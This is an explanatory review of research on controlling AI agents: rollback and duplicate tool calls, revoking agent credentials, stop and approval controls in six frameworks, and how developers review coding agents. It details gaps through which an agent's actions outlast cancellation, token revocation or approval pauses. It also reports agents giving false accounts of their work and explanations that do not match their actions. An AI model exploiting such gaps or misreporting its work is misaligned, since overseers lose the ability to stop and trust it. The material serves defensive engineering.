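Zheng and colleagues surveyed 12 agent frameworks and products and found none that guarantees a tool call takes effect only once. The reports they collected include repeated card charges in n8n and duplicate emails from CrewAI. They propose ACRFence, which sits between the agent and its tools and logs every irreversible call outside the agent. It doesn't require changes to the framework.

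After a restore, a second language model compares each new call with the log. It should disregard details that vary between attempts, such as reference numbers and times, and look at details that express the purpose, such as the amount and the recipient. ACRFence then handles the call in one of three ways:

- If the restored agent tries to pay the printer's €500 again, ACRFence returns the bank's original confirmation without contacting the bank. The agent can continue with the next invoice.
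- If the agent tries to send the €500 to a different supplier, ACRFence blocks the call, shows the earlier entry, and requires an explicit new branch. The change may be deliberate, since people often rewind an agent to try something else.
- If the call relies on a credential that the agent has already used up, ACRFence tells the agent before making the call.

Zheng and colleagues haven't built ACRFence, so nobody knows how accurately the second model would compare calls. If it overlooked a repeat, the company would pay twice. It could also mistake a second genuine €500 invoice for a repeat, in which case the agent would receive an old confirmation and record the new invoice as paid. Where a call contains something stable, such as an invoice number, a fixed rule that compares it would be easier to test than a model's judgement.

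### Permissions that return with a checkpoint

A checkpoint can also contain permissions. Suppose a manager approves the deletion of one customer's data, and an approval service gives the agent a single-use token. The agent deletes the data, and the operator later restores the agent to a checkpoint from just after the approval. The agent now has the token again and no record of having used it.

Whether a restored agent can reuse a token depends on how the receiving service checks it. A service that checks only the token's digital signature will accept it again, because the signature is still valid, while one that keeps its own list of used tokens will refuse it. In a small test by Zheng and colleagues, the signature check accepted a used token in both attempts, and the list caught every reuse.

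Restoring an agent must not also return the list to an earlier state. Zheng and colleagues cite a bug report for Vault, HashiCorp's software for storing credentials, in which a single-use token reappeared after someone restored the database from a snapshot. Restoring Monday's copy of a permissions database could likewise bring back access that an administrator withdrew on Tuesday. An operator who restores such a database should reapply any withdrawals made since the copy before letting any agent reconnect.

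*Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) proposes treating a restored agent as a new one. It gets a new identity and needs a new decision about its permissions, even if its code is identical to the old version's. A ledger outside the agent tracks what the agent and its predecessors have spent and which permissions have been withdrawn.

Suppose an agent has a budget of €1,000, spends €600, and then returns to a checkpoint from before its first purchase. The checkpoint still shows €1,000, but the ledger shows €400 left, so the restored agent can receive at most €400. If the operator runs two copies from the same checkpoint, the copies have to share the €400.

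Zhu and Wang prove that a rollback can't restore spent or withdrawn authority under their protocol if every protected action passes through a service that checks the ledger. The limit wouldn't apply to an agent that could reach the bank without going through that service. Their prototype made the expected decision in all 32 test cases, but it doesn't verify who is calling, which a real deployment would have to do.

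### Rewind, repair and replay

Resuming work safely after a restore is an older problem than AI agents. Brown and Patterson (2003), in *Undo for Operators*, built an undo system for people who run email servers. It works in three steps:

1. **Rewind:** the system returns the whole server, including its operating system, to an earlier state.
2. **Repair:** the operator fixes whatever caused the problem.
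3. **Replay:** the system repeats the users' requests since that earlier state, now on the repaired server.

Suppose an operator misconfigures a spam filter and it discards legitimate mail. Restoring a backup would remove the bad filter but lose all the mail that arrived after the backup. Replay would deliver that mail again through the corrected filter. The wholesaler could have used something similar to restore its database without losing the orders colleagues entered after 2:00.

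A separate program in front of the mail server logs each request before the server handles it, so a fault in the server can't corrupt the log. The log records what the user wanted, such as deleting a particular message, rather than what the server did. Ordinary message numbers can change after a repair, so Brown and Patterson gave every message a permanent identifier. Similarly, an idempotency key has to stay the same between attempts.

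Replay can contradict what people have already seen. If a message a user has read changes or disappears, Brown and Patterson's email system puts an explanation in the user's mailbox. If the user deleted a message because of text that has since changed, the system can cancel the deletion and let the user decide again. When the server rejects incoming mail, the system waits about four hours before making the rejection final, which gives the operator time to fix a mistake. After that, it won't deliver the message on replay, because the sender may already have reacted to the rejection. The system doesn't attempt to unsend email that has left for the internet.

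In a test with 10,000 simulated users, rewinding took about 10 minutes. The system then replayed requests about 1.3 times as fast as they had arrived, so half an hour of peak traffic would take about 23 minutes to replay. The system held new mail until the replay had finished.

Brown and Patterson's email system replays recorded requests, whereas a restored agent uses the model to generate new ones, which may differ even if nobody has repaired anything. ACRFence would bring agents closer to the email system's replay by returning recorded results for calls that match the log and requiring a new branch for those that don't.

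The repair step is easy to skip with an agent, because a framework can restore a checkpoint and continue automatically. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) examined 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. Claude judged from the recorded runs that restoring the agent's own state to just before the error would have been enough in 35 of them, and that in 56 the fault was in a plan or policy that the restored agent would follow again. Nobody tested these judgements by restoring the agents, so the counts are rough. They still suggest that an operator should find out why an agent failed, and change its instructions if necessary, before letting it continue.

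## Withdrawing an agent's access while its work is still running

An operator has to stop a failed agent before finding out why it failed. Closing the agent's program may not stop all of its work, because an agent can leave work with other services. It may have put a message in a queue, scheduled a job, passed part of its task to another agent, or reserved something that a later step will confirm. In *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, Zhu and Wang ask how an operator can establish that none of this work can still take effect.

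### A booking that goes through after the agent stops

Their main counterexample combines a reservation with a queued message. For example, suppose a company's agent is organising a conference. It has reserved a hall for €8,000 and queued a message telling a booking program on another computer to confirm the reservation. The manager then decides to call off the conference and stops the agent.

| Time | What the manager does and sees | What happens elsewhere |
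|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | The agent is working normally | The venue holds the hall, and the queue accepts the message |
| 10:01 | Cancels the task and receives an acknowledgement | The message stays in the queue |
| 10:02 | Revokes the agent's token and receives a confirmation | The booking program still has its own credential |
| 10:03 | Sees that the agent's process has exited | The booking program is still running |
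| 10:05 | Nothing | The booking program reads the message and confirms the hall |

All three signals the manager received were true, and the company still owes €8,000. Each signal covers only part of the agent's work:

| Signal | What it proves | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Cancellation acknowledged | A service accepted the request to cancel, or tried to carry it out | Whether the task, its subtasks and the messages it has sent can still take effect |
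| Token revoked | The issuer no longer treats that token as valid | Credentials derived from it, permissions that other services have cached, and requests they have already accepted |
| Process exited | One program has ended | Remote tasks, scheduled jobs, queued messages and credentials held elsewhere |
| One service reports no unfinished work | That service has nothing left to do | Messages on their way to it from another service |

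The first signal is deliberately weak. MCP and A2A, a standard for communication between agents, both define cancellation as a request that the other side tries to honour. Zhu and Wang consider this sensible because remote work may already be impossible to stop. A service can discard a task it hasn't accepted yet, but an accepted task may already have an entry in a queue. A running task may have passed credentials to other programs, and one that is nearly complete may finish before the cancellation arrives.

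### Stop controls in six agent frameworks

Cancellation can also fail inside the agent's own framework. In *Stop Means Stop*, which Zhu and Wang cite on this point, Khan (2026) tested whether an action can still take effect after a framework reports that the run is cancelled, timed out or paused for approval. Most of these tests, like Khan's tests of resuming, use small fixed programs instead of a language model.

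In all five Python frameworks (LangGraph, LlamaIndex Workflows, Microsoft Agent Framework, the OpenAI Agents SDK and CrewAI), a tool running on a separate worker thread finished its action after the framework had reported the cancellation, because the framework had stopped waiting for the thread without stopping it. In three of the five, Khan also tested tools that Python can interrupt, and these stopped properly. The JavaScript version of LangGraph failed to stop even tools written in the corresponding style. An operator pressing stop usually can't tell which kind of tool is running.

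Timeouts varied more. In both versions of LangGraph and in Microsoft's framework, the action took effect after the program had reported a timeout. CrewAI reported the timeout only after the late work had finished. The OpenAI kit doesn't let developers set its timeout on a tool that it couldn't interrupt, so they learn of the problem before the agent runs.

Every framework except CrewAI can ask for approval before an action, and in all of those the pause failed. A model can request several actions at once, and the framework may run them in parallel. If one needs approval, the framework pauses only that one. The others can take effect while the manager is still deciding, and rejecting the request then comes too late to stop them.

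Khan generated 1,000 random LangGraph workflows to find out when actions run during a pause for approval. All 577 actions in the same step as the approval request ran during the pause. None of the 363 actions that came after the approval on the same path did, and neither did any of the 331 parallel actions scheduled for later steps. A LangGraph developer can therefore avoid the problem by placing a sensitive action after the approval rather than in the same step.

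Khan then let four models drive LangGraph through three tasks, with 300 runs per model. An action took effect during the pause in 215 of the 1,200 runs (18%): 133 with GPT-4o, 56 with Llama 3.3, 26 with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and none with DeepSeek. Khan picked tasks that had already produced the risky combination of requests, and the test program placed the sensitive action next to the approval whenever a model made that combination, so the 18% isn't an estimate of how often this failure occurs in everyday use.

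How often models make such requests depends heavily on the task. In 431 turns of simulated customer service, the models mostly made changes one at a time, and they never requested a sensitive action together with a harmless lookup. But when Khan gave GPT-4o jobs with two consequential steps, such as deploying software and notifying people, it requested both steps at once in all 500 runs.

Khan also found 13 public reports of related failures, including a LlamaIndex program that ran to completion after being cancelled. None describes an action going ahead while someone was deciding whether to approve it. The evidence for that failure comes from Khan's own tests, and people affected by it may not realise what happened.

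Khan's fix, SoundGate, is a separate program that must approve every action before it takes effect. When an operator cancels a run, SoundGate rejects any later requests from that run, even if a tool is still working. With SoundGate in place, no action went ahead during the pause in any of the 1,200 runs, and each write took about a millisecond longer. This works only if every tool sends its actions through SoundGate, which for the conference hall includes the booking program on the other computer.

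### Tokens that stay valid after revocation

Agents often reach online services through OAuth, a standard that lets a program act on a user's account without knowing the user's password. An authorisation server issues the program an access token, which expires after a set time, and often a refresh token for getting a new one. If the operator revokes the refresh token, the program can't renew its access, but the current access token may keep working until it expires.

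Many access tokens are self-contained, meaning they list their own permissions and expiry time and carry a digital signature. As Insinuator's *Token Theft in Microsoft Entra ID (Part 2 of 4)* (2026) explains, the receiving service validates such a token by itself. It doesn't contact the authorisation server, so it doesn't detect that the server has revoked the token.

The service could instead check every request with the server, but each check takes time. *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (2026) treats this as a basic trade-off, because a token that services can check offline is extremely hard or even impossible to revoke, and any online check slows the agent down. When agents pass authority along a chain of tokens, each link adds to the time needed to check the chain.

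Expiry limits the damage when a service can't learn of a revocation. According to Microsoft, an access token from Entra, the identity service behind Microsoft 365, lasts one hour by default, and Entra reconsiders the user's access when the program renews the token. Azure DevOps, Microsoft's service for software teams, may therefore take up to an hour to react to a deleted account if it relies on expiry alone, according to its documentation. Microsoft tried shorter lifetimes, but found that they made services less reliable and still left some risk.

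Microsoft now uses continuous access evaluation, in which Entra notifies participating services of events such as an account being disabled, a password changing or an administrator revoking a user's sessions. The service can then reject a token that hasn't expired. Microsoft aims for a nearly immediate response but warns that it can take up to 15 minutes. Changes to group membership can take up to a day to take effect.

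The invented agent from the wholesaler example takes 20 actions a minute. If it kept its pace throughout these delays, it could take the following number of actions after the operator withdrew its access:

| How the operator withdraws access | Longest published delay | Actions in that time |
|---|---|---|
| Disables the account, and the service receives notifications | 15 minutes | 300 |
| Deletes the account, and the service waits for the token to expire | 1 hour | 1,200 |
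| Removes the account from a group | 1 day | 28,800 |

If the delay had been 15 minutes instead of 5, the wholesaler's agent would have taken 1,100 actions in total instead of 900. An agent making 100 requests a second, Parakhin's example, could make 90,000 in those 15 minutes.

How an administrator withdraws access matters more here than how fast the agent works. Removing an agent's account from a group may not end its access until the next day, though the administrator may believe it has already ended. Microsoft advises administrators who need access to end immediately to also revoke the user's sessions.

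Because services can now reject tokens early, Entra lets tokens in these sessions last up to 28 hours, compared with the usual 60 to 90 minutes cited in Office 365 for IT Pros' *Entra ID Continuous Access Evaluation and Microsoft 365* (2026). Microsoft says this doesn't weaken security, which is reasonable as long as the notifications arrive. If a service missed one and had no other check, the agent could take 33,600 actions before its token expired.

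Microsoft's list of events also concerns user accounts, but software often signs in as a service principal, an identity that doesn't belong to a person. *Revoking Access Tokens for Risky Service Principals* (Office 365 for IT Pros, 2026) discusses an August post about instant revocation for these identities. An operator should test how quickly access ends for the kind of identity the agent uses rather than assume that the 15-minute figure applies.

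An operator can withdraw an agent's access without deleting its identity. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) recommends separate "suspended" and "retired" states, which preserve the audit records. The operator can then suspend an agent as soon as its behaviour looks odd and investigate afterwards.

### A revocation that arrived but had no effect

A notification can reach a company's systems and still not stop the agent. Liu, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*, divide a revocation into six stages:

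1. The issuer records the revocation.
2. It queues a notification.
3. The receiving system acknowledges the notification.
4. The receiving system stores it.
5. Every gateway that checks the agent's requests starts refusing them.
6. No forbidden action takes effect during a set observation period.

An operator who sees the first four stages succeed may well conclude that the agent has lost its access. Liu and colleagues tested that conclusion with Keycloak, a widely available identity server, on 16 rented cloud machines. Eight gateways each cached the agent's permission, and two receivers were responsible for four gateways each. They cut the connection between one receiver and its gateways, then revoked the permission.

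The disconnected receiver acknowledged and stored the revocation but didn't pass it on to its four gateways, which accepted all 112 requests assigned to them. The other four gateways refused the remaining 113. The result was the same in all 60 repetitions, and all eight gateways refused every request once the researchers restored the connection. The 49.8% acceptance rate reflects only how the researchers divided the requests among the gateways. The experiment didn't measure how often connections fail like this.

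In a second experiment, an agent running GPT-4.1 mini worked on ten tasks involving files and a database, and the researchers revoked its access after its first tool call. When the revocation reached the gateways, they refused all 31 of the agent's later calls. When the revocation stopped at one of the receivers, the gateways allowed 344 further calls, and 145 changes took effect.

Liu and colleagues therefore call a revocation complete only when every known gateway has confirmed it and separate checks of the files and the database show no forbidden change. The result covers only those gateways and the observation period. An operator can run a simpler version of this check by using the revoked token to try a harmless write at each service. If a write succeeds, the agent still has access to that service.

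### Retiring the authority and fencing each service

None of these checks would have caught the message about the conference hall, because the booking program used its own credential. Zhu and Wang's protocol keeps track of the authority under which each piece of work began, and gives that authority a generation number. Suppose the conference agent and everything it started belong to generation 7. To shut them down, the operator goes through four steps:

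1. **Retire the authority at its source.** A central ledger marks generation 7 as retired, and from then on nobody can issue or pass on permissions under it. The ledger also fixes the list of services that the agent's work could reach. The booking program can still confirm the hall at this point, because it already has permission.
2. **Install a fence at each service.** The venue's system records that it must refuse generation 7, and checks every request at the moment it would accept it. If the confirmation arrives after the fence, the system refuses it. If it arrived before, the booking stands and the system issues a receipt for it.
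3. **Account for work in transit.** Each message between services has a unique identifier. A coordinator matches every message sent before the shutdown with a record that the recipient accepted it, refused it or let it expire.
4. **Report the result.** The answer is "quiescent" if nothing can still take effect under generation 7, "not quiescent" if some work is known to be open, and "indeterminate" if evidence is missing.

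The third step is necessary because the agent's server and the booking program can both correctly report that they have no unfinished work while a message is still travelling from the server to the program. Comparing the number of messages sent and received wouldn't be reliable either, because one lost message and one duplicate would cancel out.

If the venue's system is offline, the answer stays "indeterminate" however long the manager waits. It may stay that way permanently for a service that can't list its pending work, refuse it or make it expire. Zhu and Wang prove that no observer can do better with such a service, because it looks the same from outside whether or not it still holds a delayed request. The manager would have to settle the matter another way, such as by phoning the venue.

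The protocol requires each service to identify which generation a request belongs to, but a company can't add a fence to a venue's software by itself. It could instead run its own gateway in front of the venue's system and give the only booking credential to that gateway. The company would then control the fence, provided that no agent or program has another way to book.

The list of services also has to be complete. A certificate of quiescence doesn't cover a scheduled job that the agent set up on an unlisted server. Long-running agents can create such connections as they work, so the operator needs to record them while the agent is still running.

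### Seventeen tests without a real provider

Zhu and Wang built a prototype and tested it on 17 cases. Seven concern late effects, in which a worker program tries to complete an action after acknowledging its cancellation. In all seven, the worker had scheduled the action before anyone intervened, so the cases differ in the controls rather than in when the work began.

| Controls | Cases | Late action |
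|---|---|---|
| Cancellation only | 2 | Accepted in both |
| Cancellation, and authority retired at its source | 1 | Accepted |
| Cancellation, authority retired, and a fence at the service | 2 | Refused in both |
| The same, after the ledger restarts | 1 | Refused |
| The same, with a program that loaded its data before the shutdown | 1 | Refused |

The comparison isolates the fence's effect well. Retiring the authority prevented new permissions but didn't stop an action the worker had already scheduled. The last two cases matter because an operator couldn't rely on a fence that disappeared in a restart or that an outdated copy of the data could bypass.

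The other ten cases cover situations such as messages in transit and missing evidence. When a service couldn't be inspected or had no fence, the prototype correctly reported "indeterminate". All 17 cases ended as expected. A separate checking program agreed with every result and rejected 44 records that the researchers had deliberately falsified.

The worker was a real program, but no outside service took part. The protected actions were entries in a local record, and the service names in the tests stood for types of service. The 17 results show that the prototype follows its design, but not that a bank, a mail provider or a booking site could supply the evidence the protocol needs. Zhu and Wang don't claim otherwise, and their proof applies only to deployments that meet its assumptions, including the complete list of services.

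### Revoking one delegation without stopping other people's work

Agents can pass their authority to other agents, which complicates revocation when two teams share an agent. Suppose a sales agent and a legal agent use the same translation agent, which passes finished texts to a layout agent. The company then withdraws the sales agent's permission to use the translation agent.

The simplest method revokes everything downstream of the withdrawn permission. This cascade would stop the translator and the layout agent, unintentionally cutting off the legal team, which uses both. A cascade can also revoke too little. If only the sales agent used the translator and the layout agent belonged to another company, a cascade limited to the first company's systems would leave the layout agent with access it should have lost.

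Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, revoke only the agents that depend entirely on the withdrawn permission. They draw the agents as a network *G*, in which each link *e* is a permission passed from one agent to another. An agent has authority if at least one unbroken path leads to it from a trusted starting point, such as the company's administrator. The agents that lose authority are

reach(*G*) \ reach(*G* without *e*)

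where reach(*G*) means all agents that some path leads to, and the backslash means "except". In words, the system lists the agents with authority before the withdrawal and removes from the list those that still have it afterwards. Whoever is left loses access.

In the example, all four agents keep their authority after the withdrawal. The link from sales to the translator is gone, but the path through the legal agent still leads to the translator and on to layout. The sales agent loses only its ability to use the translator.

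When a company withdraws several permissions at once, the system needs to remove them all before recalculating who still has access. Suppose the company withdraws both the sales link and the legal link. If the system checks each withdrawal separately, it finds the translator still authorised through the other link, so nobody loses access. If it removes both links first, it finds that the translator and the layout agent have no path left. In randomly generated networks, checking simultaneous withdrawals separately missed at least one agent that should have lost access in about 21% of cases.

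VERA also lets a service check the result without asking a central server. The organisation behind each agent signs both the permissions the agent passes on and a complete list of those the agent has accepted. A dishonest party therefore can't hide the legal team's link to make it look as though the translator has lost access. The service must still trust these organisations not to sign contradictory records.

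Liu and colleagues replayed 320 withdrawals in LangGraph workflows in which the affected agent had a second source of authority. VERA kept that agent running every time, whereas the cascade always stopped it. Both results follow from the definitions, so they confirm that the program applies the rule correctly. The rule's practical importance depends on how often multiple agents share another agent. Of the 18 loop-free workflows the researchers found in public LangGraph code, 8 had a step reachable from more than one other step. The sample is small, and such steps are only a rough sign of shared authority.

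The rule works only when one valid path is enough. It would be wrong for an agent that needs permission from both sales and legal, since losing either should stop the agent. It is also too lenient if someone steals the translator's credential. In that case, the company should revoke everything the translator holds, even though this interrupts the legal team.

VERA determines which agents keep their authority but doesn't track jobs already under way. The translator may still be working on a contract for the sales agent when the company withdraws the link. Zhu and Wang's protocol would let it finish only if the legal team's authority independently covers that job and the system makes a new decision to allow it. Without these conditions, the translator could use the legal team's permission to complete the sales agent's work. The protocol therefore attaches authority to each job as well as each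 agent.

### What revocation can't take back

Revocation prevents later requests from succeeding. If the venue accepted the confirmation before the fence was in place, the company has a booking, and cancelling it for a fee would be compensation. Under Zhu and Wang's certificate, the old authority can't cause anything new, but accepted requests explicitly stay in place, so the booking may still lead to an invoice next month.

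Revoking access also doesn't remove information the agent has already obtained. An agent that has read a customer list can't read it again after losing access, but a copy remains in its conversation or in any file it has sent to another agent. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) points out that a cached result can remain after access to its source is lost. The operator can delete copies inside the company, but can only ask outside recipients to delete theirs.

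Under common law, according to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), a company that has presented an agent as authorised remains bound by the agent's dealings with anyone who acts in good faith and hasn't heard that the company has revoked its authority. If the agent made a new booking through a route the company had failed to block, the venue might be able to hold the company to it. The paper proposes sending revocations directly to the systems of everyone the agent deals with, so that those systems refuse its requests automatically. Until the venue has such a system, the manager should tell it promptly that the agent no longer acts for the company.

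## How developers review the work of coding agents

An operator usually revokes an agent's access because someone has noticed a problem, so correcting an agent's mistakes depends on people inspecting its work. Software developers are a useful group to study because they use agents heavily and their tools already save each change in a form that a colleague can check.

### Oversight before, during and after a run

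For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers for about an hour each in July and August 2025. Twelve used agents every day, and twelve worked at Microsoft, where the researchers also work. The researchers asked what the developers did before, during and after an agent's run, and sorted the answers into four forms of oversight.

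| Form | What the developer does | What makes it difficult |
|---|---|---|
| A priori control | Sets instructions and limits before giving the agent a task, such as a list of things it must never delete | Developers know little about how the agent works or where their data goes |
| Co-planning | Drafts a plan with the agent and splits the job into small tasks | It's hard to judge how much detail the agent needs |
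| Real-time monitoring | Watches the agent work and interrupts it if something goes wrong | The agent's explanations may not match its actions, and correcting it midway often fails |
| Post hoc review | Checks and corrects the finished work | The code is unfamiliar, and every correction requires another review |

The developers talked most about reviewing agents' work after the fact, and rarely watched an agent in real time. Dhanorkar and colleagues suggest this is because the developers had split their jobs into small tasks, which the agents finished quickly. Longer tasks may need more monitoring.

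How thoroughly developers reviewed an agent's work depended on its purpose. One developer read and approved every line of code that would join a larger system, because colleagues relied on them to know how it worked. Another let agents "run wild" on prototypes meant only for demonstrations.

A sample of 17 people, most of them from one company, is too small and narrow to show how common these habits are. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 practitioners and used their answers to design a survey. Of the 115 people who completed it, 107 answered the questions about permissions and oversight.

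| How respondents oversee agents | Share |
|---|---|
| Interrupt, redirect or stop the agent while it works | 69.2% |
| Check the result at the end | 52.3% |
| Set limits in advance | 50.5% |
| Let the agent run with little monitoring | 40.2% |
| Review changes step by step | 30.8% |
| Watch which files the agent reads | 26.2% |

The shares add up to about 269% because respondents chose between two and three answers on average. The 52.3% and 40.2% therefore can't be added to find how many developers leave their agents alone until the end. At least 9% of respondents both interrupt agents and let them run with little monitoring, because those two shares add up to more than 100%. They probably do so on different tasks, since 70.1% of all respondents said they pay more attention when the work is important or risky.

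The researchers recruited volunteers through industry contacts and social media. The respondents described their own behaviour, and people may well overstate how carefully they check things.

### Four shortcuts in reviewing code

Reading code that someone else wrote is slow, and agents write a lot of it. Dhanorkar and colleagues found that developers used four shortcuts.

The first approach was to check the agent's plan instead of its work. A plan is much shorter than the code, and a developer who helped write it already understands it. But the plan describes only what the agent intended to do. If it says "remove unused images" and the agent misjudges which images the website uses, a developer who reads only the plan won't see the mistake.

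Developers also treated passing tests as proof that the code was correct. Several pointed out that this works only if the tests are good. An agent that misunderstands a request can build the same misunderstanding into both the code and the tests. For example, an agent that mistakenly applies a 10% discount to each item and again to the total may also write a test that checks for both discounts.

Another shortcut was skimming the changes and the agent's explanation of them. One developer compared the agent's work with its stated reasoning and its closing summary, and was satisfied if they matched. This can catch a contradiction, but not a change that the summary omits and the developer overlooks. Agents' accounts are also sometimes false, as some of the reports collected for YoloFS showed. Users seem to know this, because 62.6% of respondents to Salerno and colleagues' survey had doubted whether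 an agent was doing what it claimed.

Finally, developers trusted the agent when they lacked the knowledge to check its work. One had released a feature written in Go, a programming language they had been learning for less than a month. They had reviewed every line, and the lines "looked legit". Another gave the same prompt to two agents and felt more confident when their outputs agreed, although two models can make the same mistake.

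*On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance* (Feng, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion from the design of 22 agent systems. Showing users an agent's reasoning helps only if the reasoning reflects what the agent is doing, and too much detail overwhelms them. In the survey, 42.1% said they sometimes skip or cut short their review of the reasoning because of time, fatigue or too much information, and 57.9% wanted lasting records or audit logs. A log is useful after an incident even if nobody reads it on an ordinary day, but an operator shouldn't assume that keeping a log means someone is reviewing it.

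### Approval fatigue and reviewing changes in batches

Permission requests have the same problem. In the survey, 47.7% of respondents said they read them carefully, 33.6% skimmed them and 20.6% approved them by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee worried about permissions at first but stopped caring after seeing many similar requests.

A tired user's approvals are also poor evidence of what the user wants. If the user clicks "allow" 200 times without reading, a tool that learns from past decisions may count all 200 actions as wanted and stop requesting approval. Salerno and colleagues therefore warn against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference.

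Letting users write general rules in advance may not solve this. Salerno and colleagues cite an experiment by Ting Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of agent actions. Some decided whether to approve each action, some relied on an automated review, and some wrote their own rules. The rules blocked fewer out-of-scope actions than either alternative. Participants had set most of their rules to "ask", so they still had to make those decisions as each action came up, and people explicitly approved most of the out-of-scope actions.

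Another way to address approval fatigue is to let the agent finish and then show the reviewer all its changes at once, as YoloFS does. Suppose an agent corrects a phone number on 30 web pages using 60 commands. Approving every command would interrupt the reviewer 60 times. A list of changes would show the same one-line correction in 30 files, so if the agent had also deleted another file, the deletion would stand out. The reviewer could also ignore any steps that the agent later reversed.

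This does seem to ask less of people, but they can't catch mistakes until later. If the agent starts with the wrong phone number, the reviewer finds out only after it has changed all 30 pages. Salerno and colleagues also cite an experiment by Jieyu Zhou and colleagues in which 48 participants preferred confirming intermediate steps to confirming everything at the end. A sensible compromise is to review each small task as a separate batch. Emails and payments still need approval beforehand unless the system can hold them until the review.

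Software teams already review code in batches called pull requests, which are proposed sets of changes that colleagues can inspect before the team merges them into the project. Agents can produce pull requests faster than people can read them, so unreviewed ones can pile up.

### One company's attempt to double its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at a mid-sized software company between January 2024 and April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The company paid for AI tools without limiting each person's use.

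The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 by April 2026, 2.09 times as many. He et al. calculated these averages from the 564 developers who had been active for at least three months. AI probably doesn't account for the whole increase. When the researchers compared developers within the same month to remove the effect of company-wide changes, they estimated that AI use had raised output by a factor of 1.46.

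The total number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold, but the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5-fold. The company relied increasingly on automated review.

| Share of pull requests | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Received a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Approved by a person without comment | 50% | 50% |
| Reviewed by an AI tool | 19% | 84% |

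If the company had started with 1,000 pull requests and ended with 3,100, these shares would mean that the number with a human comment rose from 390 to about 650. The number that no person reviewed would have risen about ninefold, from 110 to about 990.

The typical reviewer kept commenting on about three pull requests a month while the number they approved without comment doubled. One would expect this if reviewers had a fixed amount of time for careful reading and approved the rest quickly. But an approval without comment doesn't prove that nobody read the code, because a good change may need no comment.

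Some AI-written code gets more discussion in review than other code. At this company, pull requests labelled as AI-authored received about 9% more human comments than comparable ones and took about 20% longer to merge after the first human review. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) found that human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds of discussion on AI-generated code than on human-written code.

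In open-source projects, however, much AI-written code gets no visible review. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests written by people with AI closed without an explicit review. It also found that projects approved these pull requests faster and with less scrutiny when they came from people with little ownership of the code than when they came from core members. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites a study by Duma and colleagues that also found that many AI-generated pull requests had no review. A project can therefore spend more time on the AI-written code it reviews and still leave much other AI-written code unreviewed.

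### Why a flat revert rate doesn't show that review works

The company's usual measures of quality changed little. He et al. describe the merge rate as essentially flat, though it fell from 91% to 85%. The share of pull requests that revert (undo) an earlier one fell slightly. They reasonably take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but say they can't rule out other drawbacks.

The merge rate is a poor measure of quality, because a careless reviewer merges bad code as readily as good code. The revert rate counts only the errors that somebody notices after merging and chooses to undo, so it can stay the same while review gets much worse.

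| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | 1,000 | 3,100 |
| Pull requests with a defect | 50 | 155 |
| Defects that reviewers catch and authors fix | 30 | 31 |
| Defects that reach the product | 20 | 124 |
| Defects that someone notices later and reverts | 10 | 31 |
| Revert rate | 1% | 1% |

In this example, reviewers catch 60% of defects before the increase and 20% afterwards, and the number of defects in the product grows sixfold. The revert rate stays at 1% because the share of defects that people notice after merging also falls, from half to a quarter. That share could fall if fewer people understood the code. There is no evidence that this happened at the company, but a flat revert rate can't rule it out.

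Teams also often repair a defect with a new change instead of reverting the old one. He et al. therefore checked whether developers opened more bug fixes than new features in the same project within 7 or 14 days of merging an AI-authored pull request, and found no significant difference. This test misses defects that take longer to appear or that a colleague fixes.

*How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) traces known bugs back to the pull requests that introduced them, including those that nobody reverted. It found a significant difference between agents' and people's pull requests in only one of the quarters it compared. But it counts only bugs that someone eventually found, and it doesn't show how many bugs reviewers stopped. To measure that, researchers have to know in advance which changes contain errors.

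### How many defects reviewers find

Researchers can measure how many errors a review catches by planting the errors themselves. *A semi-autonomous multi-agent pipeline for high-energy astrophysics research with enforced provenance* (2026) describes such a test for AI-written scientific code, with 65 planted defects and 69 changes without defects. Each change went through automatic checks and a review by an AI agent called the co-lead. Together they stopped 64 of the 65 defects, but without the co-lead's review, most of the defects got through. The co-lead rejected 46 of the defective changes, 44 of them because of the planted defect.

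The test needs changes without defects because a reviewer who rejects everything also finds every defect. When the researchers tried eight models as the co-lead, the three GPT models found the most defects but also wrongly rejected the most good changes. They chose GPT-5.6 Sol, which had the highest detection rate, even though it also raised the most false alarms.

The 98% figure is for AI reviewers, tested on defects chosen by the researchers who built the system. It doesn't measure how many of these defects a person would have found.

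*(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) tests AI reviewers on bugs from GitHub and reports that people alone catch 50% of them. The paper explains that the researchers built the test from equal numbers of bugs that people had found before merging and bugs that people found later. The 50% therefore reflects the mix of bugs chosen and isn't a measured detection rate.

The model Claude Opus 5 identified 79.6% of the bugs that people had found before merging and 64.2% of those found afterwards, counting only its top five findings for each pull request. The average is 71.9%. The paper says that people and the model together would catch 82.1%, which follows from the same mix:

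50% + (50% × 64.2%) = 82.1%

The 64.2% is the most useful of these numbers because it shows that an AI reviewer can find many bugs that human reviewers let through. It doesn't measure how many false alarms people would have to read to catch those bugs.

*The End of Code Review* (2026) goes further and argues that agents should replace human reviewers. It says human reviewers approve agents' code because it looks right and passes its tests, and because real scrutiny takes too much effort. The growth in silent approvals at He and colleagues' company fits this description. But in the data for *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review*, projects adopted 16.6% of the code suggestions AI agents made in reviews and 56.5% of those people made.

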